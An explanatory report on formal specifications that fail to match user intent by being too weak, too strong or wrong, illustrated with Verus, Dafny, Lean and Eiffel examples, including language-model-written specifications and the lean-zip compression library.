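# Formal specifications that do not match what the user wants: too weak, too strong, or wrong

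## What a specification is, and three ways it can miss the user's intent

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a formal specification, which states what the program must do in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Engineers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic library this way, and languages such as Dafny and Verus (which works on Rust programs) bring the method to everyday code (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026, *DafnyCert*). Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof covers every input within the specification's scope. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification, which may not match what the user wanted.

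Hoare raised this question in 1969 when he introduced his proof technique in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He argued that the most important property of a program is whether it fulfils its user's intentions, and said his technique applied if someone could describe those intentions rigorously. Meeting that condition has become more pressing because large language models now write specifications as well as code, often from a sentence or two of English.

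### Contracts, and what a proof establishes

A specification for a program that takes an input and returns an output usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the postcondition describes which outputs are allowed for each of them. Together they form a contract. Hoare wrote P{Q}R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes the precondition after the keyword "requires" and the postcondition after "ensures".

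The Verus guide's chapter *Preconditions (requires clauses)* describes a function called octuple that multiplies an 8-bit integer by 8 by doubling it three times. This type holds only values from −128 to 127, so an argument of 100 overflows at the first doubling. Verus therefore rejects the function until the programmer adds the precondition that the argument is at least −16 and less than 16. The function then verifies, but Verus reports an error at any call that breaks the precondition, such as octuple(20).

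If octuple has no postcondition, Verus cannot prove in the calling code that octuple(10) equals 80, even though running the code gives 80. Verus checks each function separately, and when it checks a call, it uses only the function's contract, not its body. Once the programmer adds the postcondition that the result equals 8 times the argument, Verus can prove it.

A verifier is a program that checks proofs of this kind. Let P(x) mean that input x satisfies the precondition, let Q(x, y) mean that the postcondition allows output y on input x, and let M(x) be the output of program M on x. As Silva and colleagues formalize it, the verifier's success means that Q(x, M(x)) holds for every x such that P(x) holds. Dafny also requires a proof that M terminates on all those inputs, whereas Hoare's original notation guaranteed the result only if the program terminated.

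That formula does not include what the user wants. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) stress in *claimcheck* that the natural-language request never reaches the verifier, so the verifier cannot detect that the specification departs from it. In formal methods, a program is "correct" if it conforms to its specification, whereas in ordinary speech the word means that the program has no bugs. Computer Things, in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), gives the example of a function named inc, presumably short for "increment", that subtracts 1. The function is provably correct because its only specification is that it takes an integer and returns an integer.

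### Two sets of programs

The user's intent is the set of solutions the user would accept, whether or not anyone has written it down. The requirement is that intent as expressed in ordinary language, and the formal specification is the version written in a language a machine can process.

Let S be the set of programs M that the specification admits, meaning that Q(x, M(x)) holds for every input x the precondition allows. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of verification problems, compares sets of programs in the same way, using a hand-checked reference specification in place of the user.

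A specification is faithful when S and U are the same set. If S contains all of U plus other programs, the specification is too weak, or underspecified. If S contains only part of U, the specification is too strong, or overspecified. In the extreme case, S is empty and no program satisfies the specification. If neither set contains the other, the specification is wrong, or misspecified, because it admits some program the user would reject and excludes some program the user would accept. These cases cover every possible relation between the two sets, so every unfaithful specification is exactly one of too weak, too strong, or wrong.

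A search problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) can illustrate all three. The user has a sorted array and a number k, and wants the leftmost position of k, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. In the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the answer for k = 20 is 1, and the answer for k = 24 is −1. A faithful postcondition accepts −1 only if k is absent, and accepts any other output only if it is a valid position, the array holds k there, and no earlier position holds k.

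Agarwal and colleagues present a program that Verus verifies for this task. It is a binary search, which keeps a range of candidate positions and halves it at each step. For k = 20, it first tests position 2, where the value is not below 20, so it continues to the left. The value at position 1 is not below 20 either. Position 0 holds 10, which is too small, so the range narrows to position 1 and the program returns 1.

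The table shows whether each of three outputs satisfies each of four postconditions, with the same precondition throughout (the array is sorted). The user would accept the answer 1 for k = 20 and the answer −1 for k = 24, but would reject the answer 3.

| Postcondition | k = 20, output 1 | k = 20, output 3 | k = 24, output −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leftmost match, or −1 if k is absent | accepts | rejects | accepts | faithful |
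| Any match, or −1 if k is absent | accepts | accepts | accepts | too weak |
| Leftmost match, and never −1 | accepts | rejects | rejects | too strong |
| Rightmost match, or −1 if k is absent | rejects | accepts | accepts | wrong |

The "any match" postcondition accepts the very common binary search that stops as soon as it finds k. On this array, that program tests position 2 first and returns 2, which is not what the user asked for. The leftmost search also verifies, so a user who has the right program gets no warning that the contract would also accept a wrong one.

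The "never −1" postcondition fails more visibly. For k = 24 it allows no output, so no program can satisfy it and S is empty. Silva and colleagues call such a specification infeasible. The verifier will reject every program, including the right one, so the user at least learns that something is wrong, though the cause may be harder to identify. A proof attempt can fail because the code has a bug, because the specification is infeasible, or because the verifier can't prove a true fact without hints, and a programmer may well spend hours trying to fix code that was already correct.

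Under the "rightmost match" postcondition, the leftmost search fails to verify and a program that returns 3 passes, so both kinds of damage occur at once. Such mistakes can be very small. Amster and colleagues show a contract for a method that should remove the front element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal the array from position 0 up to but not including the last position, so [1, 2, 3] yields [1, 2] where the user wanted [2, 3]. One index is off, but the contract has the expected form, and a method body with the same mistake verifies against it.

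In the search problem, each input has a single right answer, so a postcondition that rejects the right answer on even one input, and accepts no wrong ones, rules out every program. In other problems, an overly strong postcondition can still allow some correct programs. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, discusses a method that finds the elements two arrays have in common. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected answer is [4, 5], but [5, 4] is also acceptable. A postcondition that required the order of the first array would exclude the programs that return [5, 4] but keep many others the user would accept.

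Agarwal and colleagues compare sets of input-output pairs, whereas the definitions above compare sets of programs. The two methods mostly agree, but they differ when no program can satisfy the contract. One example is a postcondition that accepts any match but never accepts −1. It is both too weak and too strong when pairs are compared, because it accepts 3 for k = 20 and rejects −1 for k = 24. Under the definitions above, it is only too strong, because no program can satisfy it, including incorrect ones.

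The same specification can be faithful for one user and too weak for another. The discussion so far assumes a user who cares only about the position returned. A user who has to run thousands of searches on 200,000 elements (the largest size in the problem statement) might reject a program that scans the array from the left one element at a time. The contract constrains only outputs, not running time, so it allows the slow scan, and even the first row of the table is too weak for this user.

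### One requirement, two readings

In the cases so far, the requirement was clear but the specification did not match it. Sometimes the requirement itself is ambiguous. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, in which the task is to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the English description allows the program to return either [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of the 2, or [1, 3, 4], with no 2 at all. The programmer in the example wanted [1, 3, 4], though many people would expect [1, 2, 3, 4].

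Endres and colleagues show two postconditions that the language model GPT-4 wrote for this task, one for each reading. The postcondition for the "keep one copy" reading requires the input and output to have the same number of distinct values. The other requires every number in the output to occur exactly once in the input. By comparing them, the programmer can pick the second and resolve the ambiguity in the English description.

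A postcondition can express the right reading and still be too weak. The empty list also satisfies the second postcondition, because it contains no number that could break the rule. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article on translating users' wishes into checkable specifications, excludes the empty list by adding a clause requiring every number that occurs exactly once in the input to appear in the output. The postcondition is still too weak, because it admits [1, 1, 3, 4]. Each number in that list occurs exactly once in the input, and no required number is missing.

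A specification can also be precise but capture the wrong reading of the request. In his 2024 paper, Lahiri reports that GPT-4, writing Dafny specifications for a similar task, took "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy of each number, when the task was to drop every number that repeats. Human reviewers had marked the specification as incorrect. The phrase allows either reading. A specification that meant exactly "keep one copy" would be faithful for a user who wanted that, but it is wrong for a user who wanted repeated numbers gone, because it accepts [1, 2, 3, 4] and rejects [1, 3, 4].

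Papers differ on what to compare a specification with in such cases. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, compare it with the requirement, and call it faithful when it allows exactly the behaviours that the requirement allows. This works for programming-contest problems, which tend to come with careful statements and test cases. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, take the meaning of an ambiguous text to be the reading that the user has in mind. That is better for "remove duplicates", where the requirement alone doesn't determine which specification is right, but it is harder to apply because only the user knows the intended reading. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of machine-written specifications, treats getting the strength right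 and committing to one interpretation of the text as separate problems.

### Terms that clash

The vocabulary of this field is not settled, and some of it is misleading. Some writers call any specification that fails to match intent "misspecified", whether it is too weak, too strong or wrong. In the strict sense defined above, a misspecified contract is both too weak and too strong. Other umbrella terms are about as loose. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of Dafny programs written by a language model, uses the phrase "weak or misaligned specifications".

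"Weak" and "strong" have a second meaning. Silva and colleagues call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some input, and strong if it allows exactly one output for every input. Their definition doesn't refer to intent, so a machine can check whether a specification meets it. But the labels don't show whether a specification matches what the user wants. A contract for the common-elements task that rightly accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4] is weak by this definition. The "rightmost match" contract is strong because it allows exactly one output for every input, even though that output is wrong whenever k occurs more than once.

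The worst clash concerns "sound" and "complete", which different authors use in opposite senses. Lahiri's 2026 article calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. Agarwal and colleagues and Dai and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only what the user intended, and complete if it accepts everything the user intended. The "any match" postcondition is therefore sound but incomplete in Lahiri's terms, and complete but unsound in theirs.

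Authors who agree about postconditions can still disagree about preconditions. Ye and colleagues give the example of a function that deletes the element at position k of an array, with the precondition that k is less than the array's size. If someone mistakenly writes "less than the size minus one", the precondition excludes the last position. Ye and colleagues call this precondition unsound because they look at which programs satisfy the contract. A contract that covers fewer inputs is easier to satisfy, so this one admits programs that fail on the last position. Agarwal and colleagues look at which inputs the precondition accepts, and they would call it incomplete because it rejects a valid input.

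| Authors | "Sound" means | "Complete" means |
|---|---|---|
| Lahiri (2026) | accepts intended behaviour | rejects unintended behaviour |
| Agarwal and colleagues | rejects unintended behaviour | accepts intended behaviour |
| Dai and colleagues | rejects unintended behaviour | accepts intended behaviour |
| Ye and colleagues, postconditions | rejects unintended outputs | accepts intended outputs |
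| Ye and colleagues, preconditions | accepts every valid input | rejects invalid inputs |

To avoid this confusion, the rest of this report uses "rejects unintended behaviour" and "accepts intended behaviour" instead of "sound" and "complete".

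## Underspecification: when the specification admits too much

A postcondition admits unwanted programs when it omits something the user cares about. The author may have forgotten a clause, written a one-way implication where an equivalence was needed, or left part of the system out of the specification entirely.

### Missing clauses

The postcondition for sorting is easy to get wrong. The obvious one requires the output to be in ascending order, meaning that no number is larger than the one after it. For the input [2, 1, 1], the user wants [1, 1, 2]. That output satisfies the postcondition, but so do [3, 8] and the empty list, which has no numbers that could be out of order. A program that returns the empty list for every input therefore verifies.

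The author might next require the output to contain the same set of numbers as the input. That excludes the empty list, because 1 and 2 must both appear. But a set doesn't count repeats, so [1, 2] still passes. If the author also requires the output to be as long as the input, [1, 2] fails but [1, 2, 2] passes, even though it has one 1 too few and one 2 too many.

The correct clause requires each number to occur as many times in the output as in the input. Only three lists contain two 1s and one 2, and of these only [1, 1, 2] is in ascending order. An author could easily stop at the version with the set and length clauses, because it already allows only the right answer for a list without repeats, such as [3, 1, 2], so tests on such lists will not expose the fault.

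### One-way implications

A postcondition can mention everything that matters and still be too weak if it constrains the output in only one direction. Lahiri's 2026 article gives the example of a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for the common-elements task. Its two clauses require that every value in the result be in both arrays and that no value occur in the result twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

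The empty list always satisfies the contract. For the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], it accepts [], [4], [5], [4, 5] and [5, 4], although the user wants both common elements. Both clauses are true of every correct answer, which may be why the reviewers missed the problem and only an automated check exposed it. The fix is to replace Dafny's ==> ("implies") with <==> ("if and only if") in the first clause. A value is then in the result exactly when it is in both arrays, so only [4, 5] and [5, 4] remain.

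A condition can also weaken a whole theorem. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard compression format, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its functions builds a table of states from the probability of each symbol, and the decompressor steps through these states. The author used language models to prove four properties of every table the function returns: it has the right size, each symbol has the right number of states, every step leads to a valid state, and for any symbol and next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead to that next state.

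The theorem is detailed, but it applies only if the function returns a table. The function can also report failure, so a version that fails on every input satisfies the theorem. The author also tests the function on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, and that version would not pass those tests.

The theorem also doesn't specify the order of the table's entries. Swapping two different entries in a correct table preserves all four properties, but the standard sets where each entry goes, and a decompressor with the altered table would misread other people's files. The tests against sample tables catch this mistake only in the three cases they cover. A function that returned those three tables and failed on everything else would satisfy the theorem and pass the tests.

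### Parts of the system that the contract leaves out

Programs often change stored data as well as returning a result, so there is more that a specification's author can forget to specify. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from EiffelBase, the standard library of the Eiffel programming language. Its linked list has a cursor that marks a position in the list or sits just before the first element. The routine merge_right inserts another list immediately after the cursor. Its original postcondition requires the new length to be the sum of the two old lengths, and the cursor to stay where it was.

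If the cursor is before the first letter of "fold", merging in "un" should give "unfold". The library's code gives "funold", but this satisfies the original contract because the list has the right length and the cursor has not moved. Polikarpova and colleagues replaced the postcondition with one that specifies the whole list as the elements up to the cursor, followed by the other list and then the remaining elements. Automatic testing against the new contract found the bug.

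Even this postcondition describes only the merged list, so it would admit a program that merges correctly and then moves the cursor or empties the other list. Polikarpova and colleagues therefore added a frame condition, a "modify" clause stating that merge_right may change the elements of the current list and nothing else. Eiffel programmers rarely write frame conditions, because Eiffel has no special notation for them and listing everything that must stay the same is tedious. In the study, the researchers found 11 bugs only because a tool had turned "modify" clauses and similar annotations into checks.

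### A compression library that need not compress

A larger example is the compression library lean-zip, whose code and proofs AI agents wrote. De Moura recounts in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that an engineer at the non-profit that develops Lean had Claude, a general-purpose AI model, convert the widely used C library zlib to Lean with little human guidance. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved the main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data smaller than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and any compression level.

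The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Slides by Lean (2026) show a version from June in which the caller chooses the limit instead.

If C(d, n) is the result of compressing data d at level n, and D is decompression, the theorem requires D(C(d, n)) = d. Identity functions, which return their input unchanged, satisfy this for data of any size. With C(d, n) = d and D(d) = d, we get D(C(d, n)) = D(d) = d, although the data is no smaller. The theorem would also hold for a compressor that adds a megabyte of zeros and a decompressor that removes them. On the slides for a March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura described the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." That is accurate for the round trip, up to the size limit, but people want more from a compression library than a correct round trip.

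De Moura reports that Claude also proved the library's round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE, the compressed format at the core of zlib, and for gzip, which wraps DEFLATE data in a header. Identity functions satisfy these theorems too. Excluding them requires a theorem that connects the compressor's output to the DEFLATE format.

*Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a guide for AI agents, describes theorems of this kind. It doesn't name lean-zip but appears to come from the same project. For each compression level, one theorem gives the bit structure of the compressor's output, and further theorems show that a bit-by-bit DEFLATE decoder recovers the original from it. The decoder first reads three bits, which indicate whether the block is the last one and what type it is. Given empty input, an identity function returns empty output, so the decoder has no bits to read and fails. The identity function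 therefore violates the recovery theorem.

Output in the right format can still be uncompressed. DEFLATE allows "stored" blocks, which hold the data unchanged behind a short header, and the compressor in the guide uses them at level 0. A compressor that used them at every level would produce valid files slightly larger than the originals. The guide's theorems for the higher levels exclude this, but they describe the output of one compressor, so a better compressor might well violate them.

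The DEFLATE standard doesn't require compression either. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* explains that it mainly specifies how to decompress, and any data that decompresses to the desired result complies. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal version of the standard in Coq, another proof language, and proved that a compression algorithm and its decompressor are inverses. The formal version also needed testing, because no proof can show that a formula matches an English document.

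Requiring the output to be shorter than the input would turn a weak specification into one that no program satisfies. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter bit strings, so a compressor that shortened every input would give two of them the same output, and the decompressor could not recover both. An author could instead limit how much the output may grow, or set a maximum total compressed size for a collection of sample files.

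Other wishes are hard to express at all. Computer Things discusses verified versions of leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. Users want the text to fill that width on the screen, but the proofs are about the length of the string. A Hebrew letter with several vowel marks counts as several characters but takes up the space of one, so the function adds too little padding. A full proof would have to deal with Unicode, whose core specification has 1,243 pages, and perhaps with fonts. Computer Things calls the proved property "weaker" than the one users want. In this report's terms, the property is wrong for such texts, not just too weak, because it also rejects correctly padded output.

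### What testing found in lean-zip

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to look for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing lean-zip with a Claude agent. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that knowing the code was verified would not bias the agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and the unpacking of ZIP and tar archives, for a total of 105,823,818 executions.

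The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, such as buffer overflows or reads beyond the end of an array. This is an impressive result for a compression library, but it doesn't follow from the round-trip theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. Fuzzers mostly feed the decompressor damaged data. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result largely to Lean's type system. Fuzzers that look for crashes and memory errors also don't check whether the compressed output is smaller than the input, so two identity functions would have passed too.

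The fuzzers did crash the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file contains a header that gives the size of the compressed data. The agent produced a 156-byte file whose header gave this size as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). lean-zip tried to read that much, ran out of memory and stopped. The ordinary unzip program first compares the size in the header with the size of the file. There were no theorems about the archive reader, so the specification allowed it to do anything.

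A similar file exposed a more serious bug in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program asks for an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, and the runtime may then write far more data than the reserved space can hold. No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug, because Lean proofs assume the runtime is correct. But a proof that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have kept lean-zip from triggering it.

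### Freedom that the user wants

As with the common-elements task, a specification that allows several outputs isn't always too weak. Suppose a program sorts the records (2, pear), (1, fig) and (1, plum) by number. Fig and plum have the same number, so either may come first. If the user doesn't mind which, the programmer can choose the fastest sorting method. But if the user wants records with equal numbers to stay in their original order, with fig before plum, a postcondition that allows both orders is too weak. A reader can't tell from the postcondition which user its author had in mind.

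Language models often mistake such freedom for a defect. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied standards for 5G mobile networks, which define message formats formally but describe in English how to handle each message. They looked for "gaps", where the standard has no rule for a message, and "forks", where it allows incompatible responses. When they gave whole standards to frontier models, inspection confirmed fewer than half of the findings, and in a third, the models had mistaken freedom that the standard grants on purpose for a failure.

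Dang and colleagues got better results by having the model treat each procedure as a state machine, a list of states and the messages that lead from one to another. Experts accepted 185 of the 197 findings from this method. In 60 cases, two independent implementations behaved differently. For example, when a legal command to release network sessions contained a single out-of-date session number, one implementation released a single session, while the other cut the device's entire connection.

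### Refinement, and why it can leak secrets

In formal methods, a program refines a specification if the specification allows everything the program can do. Where the specification leaves a choice open, the program may settle it in any way, such as by a fixed rule or at random. Refinement preserves every property that can be checked one run at a time. For instance, if the specification allows only outputs in ascending order, any program that refines it will produce only outputs in ascending order. This lets engineers verify an abstract design first and fill in the details later.

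A specification that admits too much can fail to protect confidentiality. A program that outputs a secret password refines the specification "output any value", because the password is a value. The user who wrote "any value" probably meant any value unrelated to the password.

A better postcondition can't always fix underspecification. Suppose the input is a secret bit, and the user wants a program that outputs one bit without revealing the secret. The user would accept a program that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1. A postcondition that admits both must allow either output for either secret, so it also admits the program that outputs the secret. Requiring the output to be 0 would exclude the leaking program, but also the acceptable program that always outputs 1. Every postcondition for this task is therefore unfaithful, because a postcondition constrains each input and its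 output separately, and on any single input the leaking program behaves exactly like one of the two acceptable programs.

The leak can be detected only by comparing runs with different secrets and checking whether their outputs differ. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of requirements that involve comparing runs. A trace is a record of one run, and an ordinary property is the set of traces a system is allowed to produce. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it can accept or reject a system's possible runs as a whole.

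In the example, each run can be written as a pair (secret, output). The user accepts the sets {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (1, 1)} but rejects {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, even though each of its pairs occurs in an accepted set. Clarkson and Schneider show that hyperproperties can express secure information flow, which ordinary properties cannot.

Refinement can destroy a hyperproperty. A system that picks its output at random, independently of the secret, can produce all four pairs of secret and output and reveals nothing. The leaking program can produce only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it refines the random system, but it reveals the secret. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that refinement replaces a set of traces with a subset, and a subset of a secure set isn't always secure.

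In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2005) proposed a stricter kind of refinement to prevent this. He divides a program's state into a visible part and a hidden part. Observing the visible part of an implementation must reveal no more about the hidden part than the specification could have revealed. Someone who sees the random system output 1 still considers both secrets possible, but someone who sees the leaking program output 1 knows that the secret is 1, so the rule forbids this refinement. The rule allows a program that always outputs 0, because an observer learns nothing about the secret from its output.

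The problem is sometimes called the refinement paradox, but McIver and Morgan argue that it is not a paradox. Ordinary refinement preserves only certain properties. It doesn't preserve speed either, and speed can reveal secrets. de Moura describes a hypothetical AI rewrite of an encryption library in which one branch depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. A proof of constant-time behaviour would catch this, he notes, but someone has to include constant time in the specification first.

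### What weak specifications are worth

A weak specification still excludes some programs. For example, lean-zip's round-trip theorem does not require compression, but it does rule out a compressor that loses data below the size limit. The study by Polikarpova and colleagues gives an idea of how useful such partial guarantees are in practice. They took 21 classes from EiffelBase, which programmers had used for more than 20 years, and compared the library's existing contracts with much stronger ones they wrote themselves. They did not change the code. They also kept nearly all the preconditions, because a stricter precondition can hide bugs by ruling out the inputs that trigger them.

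The AutoTest tool then ran the code on random inputs and reported any contract violations. It tested each class in 30 sessions of 80 minutes and generated nearly 87 million test cases in total.

| | Original contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs found | 48 | 103 |
| Bugs found only with these contracts | 7 | 62 |
| Mistakes found in the contracts themselves | 15 | 0 |
| Length of specification relative to code | 0.20 | 0.46 |

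The two versions together revealed 110 different bugs, and the library's developers confirmed 107 of them. Of the seven bugs that only the original contracts found, four disappeared because Polikarpova and colleagues had tightened a few preconditions, two were masked by earlier violations of the strong contracts, and one disappeared because of a side effect of the checking code. By contrast, the original contracts could not have detected any of the 62 bugs that only the strong contracts found, however long the tests ran.

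Many of the missed bugs came from gaps like those described above. EiffelBase treated two sets as unequal if they held the same elements in a different order. The original postcondition required equality to be symmetric and equal sets to have the same size, but it didn't require sets with the same elements to be equal. In another case, a routine that extends an array failed to initialize one of the new positions. The original postcondition checked only the element the caller inserted.

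Weak contracts can also lead the programmer to the wrong routine. In one class, a routine called "replace" could put a duplicate into a set. The original contracts did not rule this out, so the failure appeared only later, when "remove" deleted one copy and left the other. AutoTest therefore reported a fault in "remove", which was working properly. With the strong contracts, it reported the fault in "replace". AutoTest produced twelve misleading reports of this kind with the original contracts and one with the strong ones.

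The original contracts still found 48 real bugs with less than half as much specification text as the strong contracts. They found about 5.7 bugs per thousand tokens (the words and symbols of the code), compared with 5.3 for the strong contracts, so the extra text found bugs at nearly the same rate. Writing the strong contracts took about one person-month, plus a week of preliminary testing.

These figures come from testing a library of data structures, where it is fairly clear what the code should do. A smaller experiment on nine C# classes found nine bugs, but the code's developers did not assess them. Proofs take more work than tests. Polikarpova and colleagues cite projects that needed 1.5 to 9 times as much specification as code, which was a good reason to prove less. The effort required has since fallen. ImperialViolet reports that several language models can now prove the four-part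 Zstandard theorem in about 20 minutes.

Deciding when to stop adding clauses is harder. Polikarpova and colleagues call a postcondition and its frame condition complete if together they determine a single result for each starting state. This definition helps an author notice omissions, but it would also count the deliberate freedom in sorting records as an omission. In practice, they weakened new contracts to allow any behaviour that the comments, the old contracts and general knowledge of the data structure did not clearly forbid.

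## Overspecification: when the specification excludes acceptable programs

Any clause that excludes bad programs may also exclude good ones. The harm depends on which programs remain. A restrictive specification allows only programs the user would accept, but not all of them, so the only harm is that the implementer has fewer to choose from. An infeasible specification allows no output for some valid input, as with the search contract that never accepted −1, so no program can be verified against it.

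Approximate square roots illustrate overspecification. In *Systematic Software Development Using VDM*, a textbook on a formal method, Jones recommends requiring only that the square of the result differ from the input by at most some tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the input x is 2, both 1.414 and 1.417 are acceptable. A specification might instead require the number that the Newton–Raphson method produces. This method starts from a guess, here x itself, and repeatedly replaces the guess r with the average of r and x/r until r² is within the tolerance of x. For x = 2, the guesses are 2, 1.5 and 17/12 (about 1.4167), where the method stops. A specification that requires exactly 17/12 rejects a program that returns 1.414, even though 1.414 is closer to the true root.

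### Inputs with no allowed output

A specification with precondition P and postcondition Q is feasible if, for every input x that satisfies P(x), there is some output y that satisfies Q(x, y). Jones calls this condition satisfiability, and his method requires a proof of it for any specification that describes a result without saying how to compute it.

Suppose the user wants the integer square root r of a non-negative integer x, which is the square root of x rounded down. An author might write the postcondition r² = x, but this is infeasible because no integer r satisfies it when x is 2. A better postcondition is r² ≤ x < (r + 1)².

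| x | Integers allowed by "r times r equals x" | Integers allowed by "r² ≤ x and (r + 1)² > x" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 and −3 | 3 |
| 2 | none | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | none | none |

The better postcondition has an answer for every x ≥ 0. To find it, we can start with r = 0, whose square is at most x, and keep adding 1 while the next square is also at most x. Squares grow without limit, so this must stop at a number that satisfies both clauses. The postcondition also excludes negative answers without a separate clause. If r is −1 or less, (r + 1)² is smaller than r², so it can't exceed x when r² is at most x.

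The counting procedure is itself a program for the task. Any program that provably terminates and meets a contract shows that the contract is feasible, because it produces an output that satisfies the contract for every valid input.

The last row of the table shows that feasibility also depends on the precondition. If the author forgets to require that x is at least 0, even the better postcondition is infeasible, because no square is −4 or less. Feasibility depends on the output type as well. Without its precondition, the octuple function would have to return 160 for the input 20, and an 8-bit integer can't hold 160.

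The integer square root, like the search problem, has exactly one right answer for each input, so all the programs the user would accept give the same answers. A specification that admits one of them must therefore admit them all, and a specification that is too strong on those inputs admits no program at all.

A specification can be too strong only where the user would accept more than one output, as with approximate roots. The user would also accept any output for inputs they don't care about. If nobody will ever ask for the root of a negative number, a contract that requires 0 for negative inputs excludes good programs for no benefit.

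### Describing a method instead of a result

In a 1985 article, Bertrand Meyer listed seven "sins" of specifications written in ordinary language. *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a summary of the article, notes that a single specification contained six of them, even though it had already been revised to remove ambiguities. One of the sins is overspecification, where part of the text describes a feature of a possible solution rather than of the problem. A formal language does not prevent this, since the Newton–Raphson specification can be entirely precise and still describe a solution.

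Sometimes the user wants a particular method. Jones concedes that a specification of UK income tax deductions has to be very algorithmic because of how the tax works, so a specification that follows the calculation step by step may well be faithful. The Newton–Raphson version is too strong only because its user doesn't care how the digits are computed.

Specification writers also impose orderings that nobody needs. Suppose a program tries to open a file when the file doesn't exist and the user also lacks permission. The specification could determine which error the program reports, but Jones sees an advantage in leaving this open, because the programmer can then make the checks in any order. A user who doesn't want strangers to learn which files exist will care about the order, and can ask for a clause that specifies it.

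A specification can also impose a needless order through its choice of data structure. The ECMA/ANSI standard for the programming language PL/I is based on a formal model that contains many sequences but no sets, because some people felt that sets might be too abstract for the standards organization. According to Jones, the standard never uses the order of some of these sequences. To find out which orders matter, a reader has to inspect more than 300 pages of the definition.

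Needless clauses can also come from existing code. Jones describes a symbol table, which a compiler uses to give each name in a program an address. His specification lets the compiler choose any address that is not already in use. One implementation keeps the names in a list and uses the length of the list as the newest name's address, so the nth name gets address n. Someone who wrote a specification by reading this code might make that a requirement. This would exclude an implementation that leaves gaps between addresses, although the user only needs the addresses to differ.

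### Implementation bias

A specification for a program that stores data has to describe that data, and the description may favour one way of storing it. In the early 1970s, David Parnas argued that the specification of a module (a separately written part of a larger program) should give its users and its programmer the information they need and nothing more. He described a module through the functions that other programs can call and left out its internal data structures. Jones instead describes the stored data with an abstract model, so he needs a way to tell when the model contains too much, a fault he calls implementation bias.

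His example is a queue. The obvious model is a list of the waiting elements. A biased model keeps every element that ever joined, plus a count of how many have left. If a, b and c join and then a leaves, the obvious model holds [b, c], while the biased one holds [a, b, c] and the count 1. Joining, leaving and checking for emptiness give the same results in both models, so no program that uses the queue can distinguish them.

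To prove an implementation correct by Jones's standard method, the programmer must define a function from the data the implementation stores to the corresponding state of the specification. An implementation that stores only [b, c] has no such function for the biased model, because nothing in [b, c] shows whether a was ever there. The method therefore rejects an efficient queue that behaves correctly, but accepts one that never discards anything. The specification combined with this proof method excludes an acceptable program, although strictly speaking the specification is not too strong, because it allows the right behaviour.

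By Jones's test, a model is biased if it contains two different states that no sequence of operations can distinguish, such as [a, b, c] with count 1 and [b, c] with count 0. The result depends on which operations are available. If elements leave the queue without the user seeing them, nobody can distinguish [a, b] from [c, d], so the obvious model is biased too. A model that stores only the queue's length would be enough.

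This kind of bias seems to be fairly rare and is not always a mistake. Jones reports that very few existing specifications failed the test. He also gives a more general proof rule that replaces the function with a relation, so that [b, c] can correspond to many histories, which lets the efficient queue pass. He recommends some bias when the full set of operations is not yet known, because a model that fits today's operations too closely is hard to extend. Bias can also make a specification clearer. For a program that reports the average and standard deviation of a collection of numbers, the obvious specification stores all the numbers, although a program needs only their count, sum and sum of squares.

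### Specifications that only a miracle could meet

In the 1970s, Edsger Dijkstra proposed laws that every program must obey, including one he named the Law of the Excluded Miracle. *Programming with Miracles* (Joshi, 2010) explains that this law captures the intuition that a program started in any given state must either finish or run forever. A program can't finish in a state that satisfies an impossible condition. The specification "r times r equals x" requires this for x = 2, because the program must finish but no final state is allowed.

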